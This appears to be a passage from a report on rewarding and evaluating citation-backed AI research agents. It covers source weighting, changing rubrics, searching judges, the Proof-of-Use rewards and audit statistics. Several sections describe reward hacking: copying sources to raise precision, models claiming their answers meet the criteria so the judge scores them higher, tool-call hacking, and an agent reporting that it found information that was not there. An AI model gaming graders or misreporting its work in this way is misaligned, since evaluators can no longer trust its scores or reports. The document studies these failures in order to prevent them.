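An evaluator could estimate the weights by checking a sample of claims from each kind of source. If 98% of claims on dated museum notices and 70% of claims on undated pages are true, an answer copied from the Harbour Museum's old page would earn 0.70 instead of 1.

There is little evidence on how well this works as a reward. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar measure in a test of research agents on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. The test scores whether a report contains the kind of evidence requested, separately from whether its citations support its claims. But the paper uses this measure only to test finished agents, so the results can't show whether rewarding better sources makes answers more truthful.

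A model could exploit the weights by citing a sponsored article on a reputable site, or a respected journal that repeats an invented claim. Weighting individual pages instead of whole websites would help with sponsored articles, but it would take more work. The formula also gives a high score to an irrelevant passage copied from a good source, so it needs a separate check that the answer addresses the question.

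### Criteria that change during training

Shao and colleagues' main contribution is a way to add new criteria when a model finds a new way to exploit the existing ones. Their agent, DR Tulu, has 8 billion weights and writes long reports with citations. At each training step, it makes several attempts at a question. Another language model compares the attempts and writes new criteria that describe good features or faults. For example, it can add a criterion that penalizes copying retrieved text word for word as a way to raise citation precision.

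An AI judge gives each report a mark *m*ₖ of 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion *k*. If criterion *k* has weight *w*ₖ, which is negative for a fault, the score is

score = Σ *w*ₖ*m*ₖ / (sum of the positive weights).

After the full training, DR Tulu's average on four tests of long answers rose from 53.9 to 65.6, about the same as OpenAI's much more expensive research agent. In a separate comparison, updating the criteria added up to 2 points over keeping them fixed. The training also included a separate reward for citations, but a run that continued without it did about as well as one that kept it.

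The method may fail to detect a trick once every attempt uses it, because it drops any new criterion on which all the attempts get the same mark, to limit costs. If every report copies its sources, a criterion that penalises copying gives them all the same mark, so the method drops it. A fixed limit on copied text, or a comparison with reports from before training, would still detect the copying.

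Shao and colleagues also found that the runs with the highest training rewards didn't necessarily do best on outside tests. They suspect that models learn to score well with the particular judge used in training. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes one way this happens, in which models increasingly claimed that their answers met the criteria. The judge could still give these answers high scores when the requested explanation was missing, so the researchers had a judge regrade such answers and quote the text that met each criterion.

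Quoting the evidence doesn't help if the checklist leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that even when a strong judge applies a checklist correctly, training can raise the checklist score while making answers less precise, relevant and concise. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this by also measuring the share of an answer's content that is both necessary and correct. The reward is the harmonic mean of this share and the checklist score, so a long answer full of useless facts can't earn a high reward.

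### Searching for contrary evidence

WebGPT's labellers saw only the references the model had chosen, which rewarded cherry-picking. A judge that does its own searches can find evidence the model left out. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained such a judge to compare two long answers after looking up evidence. The training rewarded the judge's choice of search tools only if its final verdict was right.

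Hu and colleagues' judge picked the better answer 91.3% of the time on questions about general knowledge, science and medicine, compared with 63.2% for the best commercial model given search tools. But the researchers created the answer pairs by having a language model respond once with a reference document and once without it, and they labelled the response written with the document as better. The judge may therefore have learned to recognise text based on a document, which would favour copying. A different judge, with no search tools, rose from 54.2% to 68.0% after training on the same pairs, so a judge can guess some of the labels without looking anything up. On two general tests with other kinds of labels, Hu and colleagues' judge averaged 78.5%, about the same as an existing judge without tools (78.1%).

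In a debate, one model defends an answer, another earns a reward for showing that the answer is wrong, and a judge decides between them. This gives the second model a reason to look for contrary evidence, such as the Harbour Museum's new notice when the first model cites the old page. The GopherCite paper suggests debate for claims that no single quotation can support, but doesn't test it.

An opponent who is rewarded for finding disagreement will often find it even when the answer is true. In the earlier example, a museum opens at 10 or 11, and five independent pages are each right 90% of the time. If the answer "10" is right, there is a 41% chance that at least one page says 11. If it is wrong, at least one page almost certainly says 11. Learning only that the opponent has found such a page lowers the probability that "10" is right from 50% to 29%.

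A judge who sees all five pages can do much better. If four list 10 and one lists 11, the odds in favour of 10 are 0.9³/0.1³, or 729 to 1. But in a debate where each side shows its best page, the judge sees one page for each time and can't tell which is the exception. The judge therefore needs to know how many independent sources each side found and how current they are.

### Altering the evidence with Proof-of-Use

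Unlike the previous remedies, the substitution test described earlier measures whether a model uses its sources. Researchers change a fact in the passages and check whether the answer changes too. The test also needs no planted loophole. Researchers can plant one in programming tasks and count how often models use it, but Naboulsi notes that this is impossible for fake citations, because any request for support already gives a model the chance to invent one.

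*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds a related test into training. The test is meant to prevent what the paper calls tool-call hacking, in which an agent gets good rewards by calling search tools in the right format, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. An agent might search the web because training rewards searching, then answer from memory. It might also use the same tool for everything.

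Proof-of-Use gives every piece of retrieved text an ID number. After each search, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the numbers of the useful pieces. Training uses three rewards.

*R*cite rewards valid citations. Each step after the first scores 1 if its output has the right format, the cited numbers exist, and the agent cites something if and only if it has called the results helpful. Otherwise the step scores −1. *R*cite is the average of these scores, or 0 if the agent answers without searching.

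**Sensitivity to evidence.** Let *q* be the probability that the agent calls the real results helpful, and *q*′ the probability after the researchers change them. The reward is

*R*test = *s*(*q*′ − *q*).

If the agent had called the results helpful, the researchers replace the cited text with text on another subject and set *s* to −1. An agent whose probability of calling the results helpful falls from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, while one whose probability barely changes earns almost nothing. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, they replace one document with invented text that looks relevant and set *s* to 1, so the agent earns more if it now calls the results helpful. The main version tests one randomly chosen step per answer.

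**Support, then correctness.** The third reward combines the cited evidence's support for the answer (*R*sup) with the answer's agreement with an answer key (*R*cor):

*R*ans = *aR*sup + (1 − *a*)*R*cor, where *a* = σ(κ(τ − *c*)).

Here *c* is a running average of the agent's correctness, τ is a threshold, κ sets how quickly the balance shifts, and σ keeps *a* between 0 and 1. Support counts for more early in training, when most answers are wrong, and correctness comes to count for more as the agent improves.

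The total reward is

*R* = (*R*cite + *R*test + *R*ans)/3,

or −1 if the output has the wrong format.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two sets of questions and tested it on those and five others. The table shows the share of answers that an AI judge accepted, averaged across the seven sets.

| Agent | Accepted answers |
|---|---|
| Proof-of-Use | 67.4% |
| Proof-of-Use, imitating examples only | 41.9% |
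| DeepResearcher, with web tools | 61.8% |
| DeepResearcher, with the same tools as Proof-of-Use | 60.2% |

DeepResearcher is an earlier agent trained with rewards only for format and correct answers. When given more tools, it performed slightly worse overall, and 94.6% of its tool calls were web searches. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered its score on biomedical questions from 38.9% to 31.8%, while Proof-of-Use's score fell only from 45.6% to 43.9%. In another example, the researchers replaced a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, while Proof-of-Use reported finding nothing relevant and decided to try another tool.

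The improvement in answers is fairly large, but it isn't clear how much comes from the evidence test. Proof-of-Use first learned from examples written by GPT-5, which may have given it an advantage over DeepResearcher. But testing two steps per answer instead of one made training more stable and improved the final result, which suggests that the test helps.

However, the evidence test measures the agent's judgment of the search results, not its final answer. An agent could learn to call relevant text helpful and irrelevant text unhelpful, then ignore both and answer from memory. The citation reward is easier to exploit, since any real identification number earns it. The invented text doesn't have to be true, so the second version of the test may teach an agent to accept anything that sounds relevant.

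A developer could make the reward stricter by changing a fact in the cited text and checking the final answer. But rewarding the agent for repeating the false fact would train it to be credulous, as in the methods that train models on altered passages. The developer could instead give full credit if the answer follows the altered text or points out that it looks wrong, and no credit if the agent cites the altered text for the original fact. The agent would still need a separate reward for true answers to ordinary questions.

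### An audit of two systems

Suppose an evaluator checks 100 claims from each of two invented systems. A misused source contains words that seem to support a claim but mean something else in context. A wrong source misstates the facts. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every claim with either problem is false, no claim has both, and all the other supported claims are true.

| | System A | System B |
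|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 90 | 80 |
| Supported, but the source is misused | 9 | 2 |
| Supported, but the source is wrong | 9 | 2 |
| Supported by a sound source, fairly used | 72 | 76 |
| Unsupported but true | 6 | 12 |
| **All true claims** | **78** | **88** |

The support score puts A first by 10 points, but B makes 10 more true claims. Checking the context and sources of the supported claims alone puts B ahead, 76 to 72. The remaining 6 points of B's lead come from true but unsupported claims, which the support score treats as failures.

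A sample of 100 claims is too small to be sure of this ranking. If *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ are the two shares of true claims and *n* is the number checked per system, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about

1.96 √[(*p*ᴬ(1 − *p*ᴬ) + *p*ᴮ(1 − *p*ᴮ))/*n*].

With *n* = 100, the margin is 10.3 points, slightly more than the difference. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 430 claims per system. Claims from the same answer often share an error, so the evaluator should take them from many answers.

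### What a report should state

A single overall score can hide a difference like the one between A and B, so a report should give separate figures for:

- **Support.** The share of claims that the cited text supports, with a note on what counts as a claim and how much of each source the judge read.
- **Context.** The share of supported claims that represent the source fairly.
- **Source soundness.** The share of supported claims whose sources are accurate and current, and which no journal has retracted.
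- **Provenance.** How often the answer changed when the evaluator changed the evidence, or a statement that nobody tested this.
- **Truth.** The share of all claims that are true, including unsupported ones, and how the checkers decided.
- **Abstentions.** How often the system declined to answer, both when it had enough evidence and when it didn't. The number of true answers per 100 questions is also useful, because a system can avoid errors by answering only easy questions.
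- **Judge error.** How often the AI judge accepted good and bad claims that people had already labelled.
- **Sample size.** The number of questions, answers and claims, with margins of error.
- **A pure-copying baseline.** The scores of a program that returns the top search result and cites it. If it matches the system on support, the support score gives no evidence that the system is better than a search engine.

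The judge's error rates allow a rough correction. If the judge accepts a share *u* of good claims and *v* of bad ones, the estimated true share is

(score − *v*)/(*u* − *v*).

For a judge that accepts 83% of good claims and 51% of bad ones, like one described earlier, this means dividing by 0.32, the difference between the two rates. A 2-point error in the score then becomes an error of about 6 points in the estimate, so it is better to replace a judge this weak than to correct its scores.

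### Which checks to keep when money is short

The most important check to keep is having people judge whether claims in a small random sample are true, including unsupported claims. At 15 minutes per claim, they can check 160 claims in 40 hours. If about 80% are true, this sample is enough to estimate one system's truth rate to within about 6 percentage points. The checkers have to open the cited pages anyway, so they can also record misused and outdated sources with little extra work.

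The pure-copying baseline is also worth keeping because it needs only one extra run through the automatic scorer. Programs can easily test links and look up retractions for every citation. An automatic support score is useful for finding claims that need attention, as long as the evaluator doesn't present it as a measure of truth.

An evaluator can limit tracing to claims that would do serious harm if false. A buyer who only wants to know whether answers are right can usually skip the provenance test, but a developer should keep it if the system's answers have to change when its documents do.
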